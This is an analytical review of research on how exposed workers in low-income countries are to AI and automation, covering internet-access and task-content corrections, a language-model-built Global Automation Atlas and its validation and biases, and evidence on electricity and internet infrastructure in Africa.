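The argument is stronger on the missing gains than on the losses. A driver with no internet connection cannot use a chatbot, and so cannot benefit from one. But a clerk's internet access at home is weak evidence of whether the clerk's employer could automate the job. That depends on the employer's records, wages and volume of work, as in the earlier invoice example. Clerks may be online more often than drivers simply because office jobs pay better.

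The risk is more direct where the work arrives over the internet. A 2025 study of an online labour marketplace by Betai and Chen, cited by Gmyrek and colleagues, found that outsourced service positions fell by an average of 39% after ChatGPT launched, and the value of the contracts by 48%. The World Bank describes the wider evidence on outsourcing as mixed, since some studies suggest that AI could increase it and others find no measurable effect. It also reports that ChatGPT's launch reduced demand for automatable jobs much less in low- and middle-income countries than in high-income ones. This gives little sign so far that the losses are happening quickly, though it does not refute the asymmetry, which compares losses with gains within the same country.

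### Whose internet connection?

In Latin America and West Africa, the surveys behind these figures record whether a household has internet access, but in most of the rich countries they ask individuals how they use computers, phones and tablets outside work. To make the two comparable, Gmyrek and colleagues looked at Chile, which has both kinds of survey, and chose the individual question whose result came closest to the household one (the two figures were 97.2% and 97.4%). This is a weak check, because nearly everyone in Chile is online and almost any sensible question would produce a figure near 97%. It cannot show how well the questions match in a country where one worker in ten is online.

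Household internet access can overstate or understate a worker's actual access. The connection may be a phone that belongs to someone else in the family, or the worker may spend the day at a market stall without a signal. But a secretary with no internet at home may use it all day at the office. The data also go out of date quickly. Mali's survey dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and some workers who were offline then will have bought a smartphone since.

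For 18 countries, including India, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Ethiopia, there was no usable survey question about internet access. The researchers instead predicted access from each worker's age, sex, education, occupation and industry, together with national figures such as income and electricity supply. The model classified 83% of people correctly where they could check it. Including occupation and education matters for the asymmetry, because if clerks are online more often than drivers in the countries with data, the model will tend to predict the same for Ethiopia, whether or not it is true there. The measured evidence on low-income countries comes from Burkina Faso, Guinea-Bissau, Mali and Togo, all in West Africa.

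Demombynes and colleagues made a similar correction for electricity and faced the same problem. About 41% of workers in the low-income countries they studied had no electricity at home, compared with 5% in the lower-middle-income countries. Within the low-income countries, the share was 51% in rural areas and 9% in towns. They assumed that workers had similar access to electricity at work and at home, and they estimated access where surveys had not asked about it. They also counted a household as having electricity even if the supply often failed or cost too much to use.

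### What people with the same job title do

The other correction accounts for what workers actually do in their jobs. Lewandowski and colleagues used the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs mostly in richer countries. They used STEP, a World Bank survey of people in towns and cities, for many poorer countries, and a similar survey for China. They turned workers' answers into exposure scores with a formula estimated from data on Americans, as the first section explained.

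They started from the same Felten index as Demombynes and colleagues. With fixed scores, average exposure in the least developed countries of their sample was about 0.5 standard deviations below the American average. When they scored workers using the workers' own answers, the gap grew to 0.8 standard deviations. If American scores followed a bell curve, the change would move the average worker in those countries from about the 31st percentile of American workers to about the 21st.

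The part of the gap above the original 0.5 comes from how people in different countries answered the survey, not from the change of index. Lewandowski and colleagues tested this by using the survey questions to score American occupations and applying those scores to every country. The resulting gap was close to 0.5.

The differences are largest among managers, professionals and technicians. Clerks have the highest exposure in every income group, and their scores rise little with national income except in the richest countries. A fixed score is therefore probably more accurate for a billing clerk in a poor country than for a manager there, which gives some support to the ILO's concern about office jobs.

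Lewandowski and colleagues also examined which characteristics of workers and countries are associated with higher exposure. The table compares two versions of the result, one using income per person as the measure of a country's development and the other using the World Bank's Human Capital Index, which combines schooling, test scores and survival rates.

| Share of the variance between countries | With income per person | With the Human Capital Index |
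|---|---|---|
| Computer use in the worker's sector | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| Workers' education, literacy, age and sex | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Mix of occupations | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| Firms' technology and global ties | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| The measure of development itself | 0.8% | 15.8% |
| Change between survey rounds | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Unexplained | 15.5% | 14.3% |

Computer use ranks first in the version that includes income per person. In the other version, the two human capital rows add up to 32.4%, more than the share for computer use. Countries with good schools also have many computers, so a comparison of a few dozen countries cannot cleanly separate the two.

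Firms' global ties matter less. In poorer countries, exposure tends to be lower where more of what the country produces goes into other countries' exports, contrary to the common intuition that trade brings modern work. Many of these countries sell crops or minerals, and the jobs involved are often routine. The association weakens as countries get richer and disappears at about twice the sample's average income. Among workers in the same detailed occupation, the average association was too small to distinguish from zero, although the pattern by income remained.

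### How much of this is just computer use?

The formula has to infer abilities from a short list of questions, and one of these, how often a person uses email, enters the estimates for nearly all of the 35 abilities in the index. The score for memorisation, for example, depends on how often someone emails, gives presentations and plans their own activities. A trader in Accra who remembers what 100 customers owe but never sends an email would get a low memorisation score. The link between exposure and computer use is therefore partly built into the measure.

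The exposure measure still reflects more than computer use, because the survey also asks about tasks such as filling in forms, reading manuals and calculating prices. But the poorer countries had fewer usable questions, often with only yes-or-no answers. When Lewandowski and colleagues recalculated exposure using only the questions and answers available in STEP, the new country averages had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the originals. That is high enough to show a broad pattern but not to rank countries with similar averages.

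The surveys are also old, with STEP's interviews dating from 2012 to 2014. Between the early 2010s and the early 2020s, exposure rose in 12 of 13 high-income countries, mainly because people's tasks changed within the same occupations. If work in Ghana or Kenya has changed in a similar way, the survey figures for those countries are now too low.

Lewandowski and colleagues used national statistics to extend their estimates to 55 more countries, for a total of 108. The statistics included income, urbanisation and, for several groups of occupations, internet use. These predictions are not new evidence that exposure follows digital infrastructure, because internet use is one of the inputs. They also exclude countries poorer than Kenya, such as Burundi and Mali, because Kenya was the poorest country surveyed. The paper's abstract describes the gap of 0.8 as one between low-income and high-income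 countries, but the paper has no survey evidence on most of the world's poorest economies.

Among the 94 countries that also had employment data, low- and lower-middle-income countries have 40.2% of the workers. They have only 16.7% of the most exposed quarter of all jobs, but 61.8% of the least exposed quarter.

### One survey question, several kinds of task

Gmyrek and colleagues made their own correction for job content, using PIAAC for 31 countries and STEP for 15. They had trouble comparing the two surveys because PIAAC mostly measures how often people do something, while STEP mostly records whether they do it. On average, 38% of STEP respondents did not answer the questions about reading at work.

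They took their solution from *Technology and the Task Content of Jobs across the Development Spectrum* (2023) by Caunedo, Keller and Shin. The questions about using a computer at work are worded identically in both surveys, and almost everybody answered them. For each kind of task, such as reading, creative thinking or working with the hands, the method uses PIAAC to estimate a straight line:

amount of the task = α + β × computer use

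It then applies the same equation to each STEP worker's computer use to predict how much of the task that worker does. The method assumes that computer use and the task are related in the same way in every occupation and country.

A wholesaler in Ghana might spend the day working out, on paper and in her head, which customers can pay. The equation would give her a low analytical score because people in the PIAAC countries who do not use a computer at work do little analysis. It cannot detect the analysis she does without a computer.

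The ILO study reports that workers in poorer countries use computers less and do less analytical and interpersonal work, even in occupations with the same exposure. For the countries covered by STEP, these are one finding, because the researchers calculated the task figures from workers' answers about computer use. The adjusted exposure scores are not independent evidence either, because the researchers predicted them from computer use and three kinds of task. These scores rise more steeply with national income than the original ones, as any measure built on computer use would. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka drop in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore move up.

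Caunedo, Keller and Shin tested their method and, according to Gmyrek and colleagues, found that the predicted task measures correlate strongly with measures built from STEP respondents' own answers. This suggests that the method ranks workers in roughly the right order. Comparing countries also requires scores at the right level, which a strong correlation cannot establish. If the equation scored every worker in Ghana too low by the same amount, Ghana's average would be wrong but the correlation would not change.

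Direct answers with detailed occupation codes were available for only seven countries, all in Europe except Chile. The relationship between exposure and tasks looked broadly similar across them, though Chileans reported more interpersonal work at every level of exposure. All seven are high-income, so they are a poor test of how work differs in Ghana. The study's comparison of tasks by income group includes no low-income group.

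Gmyrek and colleagues at the ILO see their results as support for those of Lewandowski, Madoń and Park. The support is limited because both teams used PIAAC and STEP data and relied heavily on questions about computers. The Lewandowski study is better evidence that tasks differ between countries, since it uses workers' own answers about what they do. The ILO study mostly adds that computer use is lower in poorer countries, even among people with exposed job titles.

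### Why the two corrections cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the corrections for internet access and job content would probably make the exposure estimate too low, because people who are offline are also likely to do little work on a computer. Suppose that, of the people in the 15% of jobs exposed in low-income countries, half are offline and half do too little computer-based or analytical work for AI to help much. If the two halves were unrelated, the corrected figure would be 15% × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3.8%. If they were exactly the same people, it would be 7.5%.

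The ILO study does not attempt this calculation. It corrects the share of exposed jobs for internet access but does not convert its task-adjusted scores back into a share of jobs, because its gradients also depend on how scores vary between the tasks in each occupation. The 15% therefore has no task-adjusted counterpart, and Mali's 1.2% is not adjusted for the work Malians actually do. Garg and colleagues avoid the problem of overlap by having a language model assess all the local conditions at once, so their results depend on how much information the model has about workplaces in Mali.

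## Can a language model judge what is automatable in each country?

For each rating in the Global Automation Atlas, Garg and colleagues gave a language model a long set of instructions, a short task title and the name of a country. They supplied no figures on wages, power cuts or office equipment, so any information the model used about a country such as Mali came from its training data. Its ratings could reflect real knowledge of Malian workplaces or only a general impression of poor countries. The two are hard to tell apart because both would produce low scores for Mali.

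### How the Atlas works

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, rated 18,797 O\*NET tasks in each of 124 countries. Together, these countries have about 99% of the world's people and economic output. The results cover all but 52 of the 2.33 million task-country pairs.

Each rating places the task on the 0-to-3 scale described in the first section, where only levels 2 and 3 count as exposed. Across all countries, 34.5% of the ratings were at level 0, 24.1% at level 1, 33.8% at level 2 and 7.5% at level 3.

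The model was instructed to consider "typical" workplaces in the named country around 2026, which excluded leading firms, isolated pilots and custom systems that depend on donor or vendor support. The technology also had to be already available as a commercial product or widely used open-source software. Suppose an aid agency pays for custom software that schedules staff at three hospitals in Juba, the capital of South Sudan. Even if the software works well, staff scheduling should not count as exposed in South Sudan because of it, since an ordinary hospital there could not expect the same help. The rule keeps a few showcase projects from raising a country's score, but it also means that the scores do not measure what a well-funded programme could achieve.

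The model also assigned each task to one of five technology channels, according to what the automated work produces:

- Physical execution: machines that act on objects, such as warehouse robots.
- Rule-based workflow: software that follows fixed steps, such as a payroll program.
- Information transformation: systems that translate, summarise, transcribe or draft.
- Planning and control: software that chooses schedules, routes or allocations.
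- Inference and scoring: systems whose product is a prediction or a label, such as a credit-risk score.

A separate label records whether AI is central to the automation, meaning that the task could not be automated in much the same way without a component that learns from data. A payroll program with fixed rules, for example, does not count as AI. The Atlas therefore measures exposure to automation in general, so its percentages are not comparable with the International Labour Organization's figures for generative AI.

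### What the ratings show

The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3% (about 620 tasks) in South Sudan to 61.6% (about 11,600) in China. These are shares of the American task list with every task counted once, not shares of workers. The average is 15% for the 16 low-income countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 56% for the 24 high-income countries in Europe and Central Asia. Exposure does not always rise with income. China scores above every richer country, and in the Middle East and North Africa, the lower-middle-income countries average 48% and the upper-middle-income ones 39%.

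In low-income economies, 43.2% of all task ratings are exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies. The United States and Canada average 57% exposure, so roughly three-quarters of the tasks exposed under American conditions are not exposed in a typical low-income country.

Local conditions also change how occupations rank by exposure, which a single national readiness score cannot do. The typical rank correlation with the US ranking is 0.95 in high-income countries and 0.76 in low-income ones. Of the ten most exposed occupations in the United States, an average of 7.0 are also in the top ten in a high-income country, compared with 4.6 in a low-income country.

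Differences between occupations account for 48.8% of the variation in occupation scores, and differences between countries account for 43.9%. Only 7.3% comes from particular combinations of the two, such as an occupation that scores unusually high for the country it is in. Much of what the Atlas adds to a fixed score could therefore come from moving every occupation in a country up or down by the same amount.

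Bookkeepers and surgeons show how the remaining part works. The table gives average scores on the scale from 0 to 3.

| Occupation | High-income countries | Low-income countries | Low-income score as a share of the high-income score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and audit clerks | 2.91 | 1.85 | 64% |
| Interpreters and translators | 1.70 | 1.07 | 63% |
| Accountants and auditors | 2.32 | 1.22 | 53% |
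| Cashiers | 2.12 | 0.97 | 46% |
| Software developers | 1.62 | 0.66 | 41% |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 1.86 | 0.62 | 33% |
| Surgeons | 1.04 | 0.24 | 23% |
| Farm labourers (crops) | 1.59 | 0.33 | 21% |

Bookkeepers in low-income countries have about the same score as truck drivers in high-income ones. Surgeons in low-income countries average 0.24, which means that the model gave at least three-quarters of their work a zero. Across all countries, the model labelled 85% of bookkeeping, but almost none of surgery, as work where technology mainly replaces labour. It labelled 11% of surgery as work where technology mainly helps the surgeon.

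Garg and colleagues checked the scores for these occupations because earlier research gives strong expectations about them. The scores mostly match those expectations, but this is weak support because the model's training data probably include that research.

In low-income countries, most of the exposed tasks need only rule-based software. Its share falls to about 40% in the lower-middle-income group and to 25% in high-income countries. The share for physical machinery rises from about 5% in low-income countries to 25% in high-income ones. AI is central to roughly 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest.

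For example, the model rated 69% of billing clerks' work as exposed to automation in low-income countries and 95% in high-income ones, a fairly small gap. But AI is central to only 10% of the exposed work in low-income countries, compared with 65% in high-income ones. An estimate limited to AI would miss most of the automation that the model rated as feasible for these clerks in low-income countries.

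In every country, tasks where technology mainly replaces labour outnumber those where it mainly helps workers. Countries with more informal employment have fewer exposed tasks, but a larger share of those tasks are labour-replacing. The link between informality and this share reverses once Garg and colleagues account for income per person, so it is not good evidence that informality itself makes workers easier to replace.

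### The reasons behind the ratings

To explain the differences between countries, Garg and colleagues first tested which national statistics best predict a country's share of exposed tasks, using the 68 countries with complete data. Income per person and internet use contributed most, followed by schooling and the quality of government. Together, such statistics explain about 93% of the variation in average exposure between countries. But they explain only about 11% of the variation left after removing the average for each income group, so they mostly account for the gap between rich and poor countries. The statistics are also too closely related to separate their contributions. Two of the measures of government quality, for example, have a correlation of 0.96.

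These associations describe the model's judgements, and the model may have known which countries are rich and well connected when it made them. They can show which national conditions go with a low rating, but not whether better internet access would make more tasks worth automating.

The other analysis examined the model's short explanations for its ratings. Garg and colleagues removed place names and used one set of explanations to identify 20 recurring themes. They then counted these themes in 2,000 new pairs of explanations, each pair covering a task that the model rated as exposed in one country and unexposed in another. The counts for all 20 themes differed clearly between exposed and unexposed ratings. Explanations for exposed ratings more often mentioned machinery, structured records and connected digital systems, while those for unexposed ratings more often mentioned paper records,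 poor infrastructure, local knowledge and personal trust. Checking a land title, for instance, is easier to automate where there is a formal registry than where the work depends on knowing the people in the local office.

The model was told to give a reason specific to the country where possible, so the many local conditions in its explanations are not surprising. The absence of wages from the 20 themes is more surprising, because the model was also told to consider cost, and low pay can make billing software a waste of money, as the second section showed. Wages may have affected the ratings without being mentioned. If they did not, the ratings for clerical work in low-wage countries are probably too high, even if those for other work are too low.

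### Do the ratings predict what firms use?

The test most relevant to poorer countries uses a World Bank survey of the technology that firms use in common business functions. Garg and colleagues tried to predict how advanced this technology was from the Atlas's industry scores, using either the same scores for every country or separate scores for each. They predicted each country's result from the relationship they estimated in the other countries. Country-specific scores gave smaller errors in 11 of 12 countries, reduced the overall error by 12.6% and raised the share of variation explained from 35% to 50%.

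This is a success, because the method used no survey data from the country it was predicting. But the version with fixed scores uses no information about the country. The 12 countries range from Burkina Faso and Ethiopia to Poland and South Korea, and almost any measure that separates them would reduce the errors, so the comparison does not show that the Atlas predicts better than national income would.

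The local scores are also a poor guide to individual industries. Garg and colleagues removed the averages for each country, industry and business function, leaving only differences specific to a combination, such as whether Kenyan food producers use more advanced technology than one would expect from Kenya and from food production in general. The local scores explained almost none of this remaining variation (R² = 0.0008, less than a tenth of 1%). Noise in the survey could hide a weak relationship at this level of detail, but there is no sign of a strong one.

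A European test uses a better baseline, comparing the Atlas with fixed scores that already take account of each country's preparedness for AI. Adding the local scores improved predictions of how many firms use AI in 19 of 23 countries, with an average improvement of 0.9 percentage points on an error of 11.7. But here too, the local detail was unreliable. After Garg and colleagues removed country and sector averages, the correlation between the scores and actual use was −0.30, so higher scores tended to go with lower use. The test also covers only Europe, so it cannot validate ratings for countries such as Burundi.

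Garg and colleagues also compared the Atlas with the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 95 countries. A task takes up a slightly larger share of a country's Claude use where its local score is higher. When the score is one standard deviation higher, relative use is about 0.02 standard deviations higher. For broad groups of tasks, the figure is about 0.2. Usage data are also an uncertain benchmark. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, warn that the people in such logs are not a representative sample of workers. Changing only the platform that supplied the data changed their estimate of AI's effect on employment by a factor of 1.9.

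The Atlas's scores for physical automation can be checked separately against robot use. Across 23 European countries, these scores for manufacturing have a correlation of 0.69 with the share of manufacturers that use industrial robots.

The tests support the differences the Atlas reports between countries much more than its rating of any single task in a single country. They give good reason to believe that fewer tasks are worth automating in Burkina Faso than in Poland, but little reason to trust the model about securities trading in Burundi. Garg and colleagues interpret the World Bank and European results in much the same way, as support for broad patterns and not for individual combinations of task and country.

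### Would another model agree?

Garg and colleagues gave the same tasks and instructions to a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. In 75.1% of cases, the two models agreed on whether a task was exposed, and in 48.1% they agreed on the exact level. Their ratings were no more than one level apart in 95.0% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini put more tasks in the middle of the scale than the first model did, and many of these fell on the opposite side of the line between levels 1 and 2 from the first model's rating.

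This check tests whether two models agree about a task in a generic workplace, without specifying a country, so it doesn't show whether they would agree about that task in South Sudan. The Atlas includes no similar comparison for named countries, although country-specific ratings are its main contribution.

Rewording the instructions also changes the results. When Garg and colleagues tried three paraphrases on a sample of 1,000 tasks, again without naming a country, between 11% and 16% of the tasks switched between exposed and unexposed. The 6.7% gap for high-income economies is smaller than this and could be partly noise, but the 43.2% gap for low-income economies is far too large for wording alone to explain.

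Other research suggests that the choice of model can matter more than it did in this check. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models apply the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* to the same American tasks. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another, and agreement on individual tasks was as low as 57%. The choice of model also changed the estimated effect of exposure on employment in American counties, which was negative and significant with one model's scores but positive and insignificant with another's. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, but Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

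Yin and colleagues also object that the method is circular, because it uses a technology to measure what that same technology can do. This objection is weaker for the Atlas in poor countries, where most of the exposed tasks involve ordinary software. There the model mainly has to judge the state of offices and factories, though it has no special insight into those.

Some model-made scores are more stable. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how far AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Its occupation scores from three different models correlated at about 0.97. Stability therefore seems to depend on the question as well as the model. The question in the Atlas is broad, combining technical ability, cost, reliability and local conditions, which leaves more room for disagreement.

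Rankings also tend to be more reliable than levels. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), the share of British jobs with exposure above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model, so the study uses only each job's relative position. The Atlas's percentages also depend on how the model separates helping with a task from taking over a meaningful part of it. A stricter or more lenient model could give South Sudan a very different figure from 3.3% and still place it last. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin recommends publishing a range of estimates instead of a single number. Garg and colleagues say that their broad patterns are more stable than exact levels or the line between exposed and unexposed.

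### Local facts or a general picture of poor countries?

Using several models would not help if they all shared the same bias, and research on geographic bias suggests they might. In *From Charts to Fair Narratives* (2025), GPT-4o mini described charts that showed the same trends but had different country labels. It used phrases such as "persistent economic instability" more often when the label was a low-income country. An extra sentence in the instructions made its descriptions noticeably more positive, so the bias can be at least partly corrected.

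Other studies have found similar patterns. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) describes a study in which Manvi and colleagues gave models the coordinates of a place and its distance from nearby landmarks, then asked them to rate qualities such as attractiveness and likeability. The models gave higher ratings to places in richer countries. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models associated Western industrialised countries with credibility and resilience, and Africa and parts of Asia with negative qualities. The pattern was similar for prompts in English, Russian and Chinese, but in a task about breaches of international law, the models were harsher on militarily powerful countries.

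Naming a country can also affect an answer in ways unrelated to the country's wealth. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) added a user's location to requests unrelated to geography, such as writing a metaphor about time. The country then appeared in up to 31.7% of the answers, compared with 0.04% or less when no location was given. The rate was not significantly associated with national income or internet use. An explanation that mentions Burundi is therefore not evidence that the model knows much about Burundi.

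None of these studies covered automation or used the Atlas's model, but they show that a country's name can change a model's judgement when the model is given no relevant facts. If the Atlas's model has the same tendency, its scores for poor countries are too low, and part of the gap between South Sudan's and China's scores comes from the countries' reputations.

Some of the explanations that Garg and colleagues published read like general impressions. The model rated reading news bulletins as exposed in Côte d'Ivoire because software can summarise the news and read it out. It rated the same task as unexposed in South Sudan, and the explanation listed human presence, nuances of language and local credibility. Listeners in Côte d'Ivoire presumably care about credibility too. The explanation does not mention how well speech software handles Dinka or Nuer, two of South Sudan's main languages,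 which would have been a better reason. The explanation for heat-treating metal parts in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was that the task needs dexterity and expert judgement. The work would also need both in Belgium, where the model rated it as exposed.

Other explanations are more specific. For recording production data on batches of food, the model contrasted ERP systems in the Dominican Republic with paper records in South Sudan. The contrast may be wrong, but a researcher could check it by visiting a few factories.

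The model also seems to do more than give poorer countries lower scores. China's position at the top is hard to explain by income alone. Among 19 low-income countries, the share of exposed tasks that depend on AI has a correlation of 0.72 with the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. The model therefore seems to distinguish between poor countries in roughly the same way as the IMF, although the index is public and may be in the training data. Lewandowski and colleagues also found lower exposure in poorer countries using workers' survey answers, so the general direction of the result does not depend on using a language model.

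The model's ratings probably reflect a fair amount of information about countries but little about their workplaces. This would explain why its scores improve predictions for whole countries but not for the specific combinations. It would also make the Atlas closer to a national readiness index than one would expect from its 2.3 million ratings.

Garg and colleagues checked in several ways whether the model merely swaps one country's name for another. They found few near-identical explanations, and when they searched all the explanations for contradictions with the ratings, they flagged 0.11%. In a sample of 1,000, a second model that saw the explanation but not the rating correctly identified whether the task had been rated as exposed 99% of the time. These checks show that the explanations are consistent with the ratings, but a prejudiced rating can have a consistent explanation too. Garg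 and colleagues accept that an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its rating, and they treat the recurring themes as hypotheses to test.

The Atlas acknowledges that it measures only feasibility and that it relies on an American task list, which misses much of the work people do elsewhere, especially in informal businesses. A rating can be correct for a task that hardly anyone in the country performs, while common work such as running a market stall may have no good match on the list.

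Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that researchers should base exposure ratings on evidence, not only on what a model already assumes. For the Atlas, this could mean giving the model data on each country's wages, electricity and business software before it rates a task. Researchers could then repeat the ratings with the same data but no country name, to see how much the name alone changes the results. However, the countries that most need this evidence have the least of it, as the earlier problems with surveys in West Africa showed.

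Garg and colleagues call for checking individual ratings against local evidence. They also suggest studying governments that digitize their paper records in stages. If the model's explanations are right, automation should increase most in tasks that depend on those records, and much less in tasks that depend on trust or local knowledge.

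## What do electricity and internet connections allow, and what do they not?

The Atlas's national scores rise with internet use, but they cannot show what a better connection would change. Studies of places that gained fast internet, and of factories that lost power, come closer to showing the effects of each. Separating the two matters because "digital infrastructure" covers at least five things, which few AI tools need equally: reliable power, network coverage, affordable data, a suitable device and access to computing.

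### What low-income economies have

About 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, and roughly 85% of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Tracking SDG7* (2025), a joint report by the International Energy Agency, the World Bank and three other bodies. Such figures count connections, so they are a poor guide to whether the power stays on through a working day, as offices and factories need.

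The main source of data on phones and internet access is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The table combines its November 2026 estimates (ITU, 2026) with fixed-line figures from its *Measuring digital development* (2025).

| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 32% | 93% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | 57% | over 95% |
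| People within reach of a 5G network | 4% | 86% |
| Mobile data per subscription each month | 3.4 GB | 20 GB |
| Fixed broadband lines per 100 people (2025) | 0.6 | 39 |

4G networks, which are fast enough for most office work, reached 56% of people in low-income countries in 2025 but only 38% of those in rural areas. Many people without 4G coverage rely on 3G.

The difference between the 32% figure for internet use and the 23% in the previous year's edition does not measure one year's growth, because ITU revises its estimates for earlier years as new data arrive. Few poor countries run regular household surveys on internet use. For those that don't, ITU estimates it with models that use subscriptions, prices and national income, among other things. Some of the close relationship between income and internet use therefore comes from how ITU makes its estimates.

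Mobile data is a heavier expense for a household than for a business. In the least developed countries, a United Nations group that includes most low-income economies and some richer ones such as Tanzania, a basic mobile data plan costs a median of 6.1% of average income per person, according to ITU. The international target is 2%. In a country with an average income of $1,000, the plan would cost $61 a year. That is a lot for a farming family, but for the employer in the earlier invoice example, who pays a clerk $1.20 an hour, it equals about 50 hours of the clerk's wages. Fixed broadband, where it exists in low-income countries, costs more than a quarter of average income, which would be over $250 a year in the same country.

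Computing is the scarcest of the five. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of its data centres are ready for AI, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. A chatbot running in Europe can answer a question from Bujumbura with a fraction of a second's extra delay, so people can use AI without a data centre nearby. Local data centres matter more for developers who want to train models on local languages, or for a bank that is not allowed to send its customers' records abroad.

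### Covered but offline

Most people who are offline already live within reach of a network. GSMA (2026), the trade association of mobile operators, counts more than 3.4 billion people who do not use mobile internet. Of these, 3.1 billion live in areas with coverage, so building more masts would directly help only about one in ten.

Mobile broadband covers 92% of Africa's population, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026). About eight people are covered but offline for each person without coverage. In Malawi, a low-income country, around 80% of the population is covered but offline, according to GSMA figures in Pham (2026). These numbers are partly due to GSMA's definition of a user, which excludes people who borrow a phone or go online at work. ITU includes them, and it estimates that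 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025.

Mobile internet coverage in Africa has grown much faster than use. The share of people without coverage fell from 41% in 2015 to 9% in 2024, while the share who were covered but offline rose by nearly 20 percentage points to 64%, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. These figures imply that networks reached another 32% of the population, while the share using mobile internet rose only from about 15% to 27%.

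In GSMA's surveys, the largest barrier to getting online is the price of a handset, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, the cheapest phone with internet access cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. GSMA's members sell network access, so they have some interest in directing attention to the price of phones instead of the price of data. But these two barriers are easy to tell apart in principle, because people have to pay for a phone all at once.

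AI is making phones more expensive because data centres compete with phone makers for memory chips. GSMA reports that memory cost more than twice as much in early 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025, and that its price rose another 80–90% that spring. Together, these increases raised the price at least 3.6-fold in under a year. GSMA had estimated that a $30 smartphone would be affordable for almost 1.6 billion more people, but it now considers that price unachievable.

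### What four kinds of AI need

The figures above have different implications for different tools. The table shows, for four tools, whether the user needs an internet connection and whether a connection would be enough to make the tool work for someone who already has power and a suitable device.

| Use | Power and device | Is an internet connection necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
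| Adviser by text message | Basic phone, charged every few days | No, a phone signal is enough | No |
| Chatbot on a phone | Smartphone, charged daily | Usually | Nearly, for general questions |
| Office agent connected to company systems | Computer, power through working hours | Usually, and it must be steady | No |
| Camera-based inspection line | Cameras, a computer and steady power on site | No, once installed | No |

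A text-message adviser runs its model on the provider's computers and sends the user only the answer, so a farmer can receive it on an old phone over a network too slow for a web page. Its usefulness then depends on whether the advice is right for that field and whether the farmer can afford to follow it.

A phone chatbot needs mobile data, but written questions and answers use little of it. A 500-word answer contains about 3 kilobytes of text. Images use far more. The trader in the earlier example photographs 17 ledger entries each working day. At 2 megabytes each, the photographs would use about 700 megabytes a month, roughly a fifth of the data that the average subscription in a low-income country carries. A 3G connection could upload them, though slowly. For a user who can read and write a language the model handles well, the main things missing are a phone and a connection.

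An office agent needs much more reliable electricity and internet because it has to open files, check stock and enter orders over many steps. An interruption halfway through can leave an order entered twice or not at all. In March 2024, damage to several submarine cables off West Africa disrupted internet service in about a dozen countries, and an office that depended on a remote model would have had to stop or return to paper. A company can avoid this by running a model on its own computer, but then it has to buy a more powerful machine. In either case, the agent also needs company systems to connect to, so it can't check stock that is recorded only in a notebook.

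On an inspection line, software checks photographs of products as they pass. The computer usually sits beside the line, because sending every image abroad would be slow and expensive. The factory could therefore keep inspecting through a day without internet. A power cut would stop the inspection, but it would also stop the conveyor. In a small workshop, the cost of building such a system and the small number of identical products to inspect are more likely to rule it out than a lack of electricity or internet access.

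Two of the four uses therefore need a connection in their usual form. A connection is nearly enough for only one, the chatbot, and even then a person still has to carry out the work.

### When fast internet reached Africa

*The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* by Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen (2019) is the best-known causal study of internet access in poor countries. Until the late 2000s, much of Africa depended on slow and expensive satellite links. Submarine cables then reached different countries at different times. These cables helped most where land cables could carry their traffic inland, so Hjort and Poulsen compared places within about 500 metres of a land cable with places somewhat further away, before and after the submarine cable arrived. If employment had been moving in parallel in both groups, any new gap between them could be attributed to faster internet.

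Employment in the connected places rose by 3.1% in South Africa, and by 6.9% and 13.2% in two other groups of countries covered by separate household surveys. Hjort and Poulsen found little sign that the jobs had moved from unconnected places nearby. Most of the gain was in skilled occupations. People with less schooling also found more work, but they gained less from the shift to skilled jobs. In the countries with data on firms, they also found more new firms, more exporting, and higher productivity in Ethiopian manufacturing.

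David Roodman (2024) reanalysed the data in a comment on the paper and found that these results largely disappeared when he located the surveyed places differently or changed the definition of a connected place. The 500-metre cutoff for being connected has no clear technical basis, and most of the location data are too imprecise for it. To protect privacy, one of the surveys shifts the location of each group of households by up to two kilometres in towns and further in the countryside, so many households that seem to be beside a cable are not. This kind of error would normally hide a real effect rather than create a false one, but it makes the estimates sensitive to choices that should not matter.

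Justice Tei Mensah and Nouhoum Traoré (2024), in *Infrastructure Quality and FDI Inflows*, used the arrival of the same cables to study investment by foreign firms. They found that fast internet attracted more of it, particularly in services such as finance, technology, retail and health. This suggests one way a connection could lead to automation without much change in local firms. A foreign bank, for example, may bring its own software, trained managers and generators, and need only a link to head office. Because the study relies on the same cable arrivals as Hjort and Poulsen's, it is not a fully independent check on their findings.

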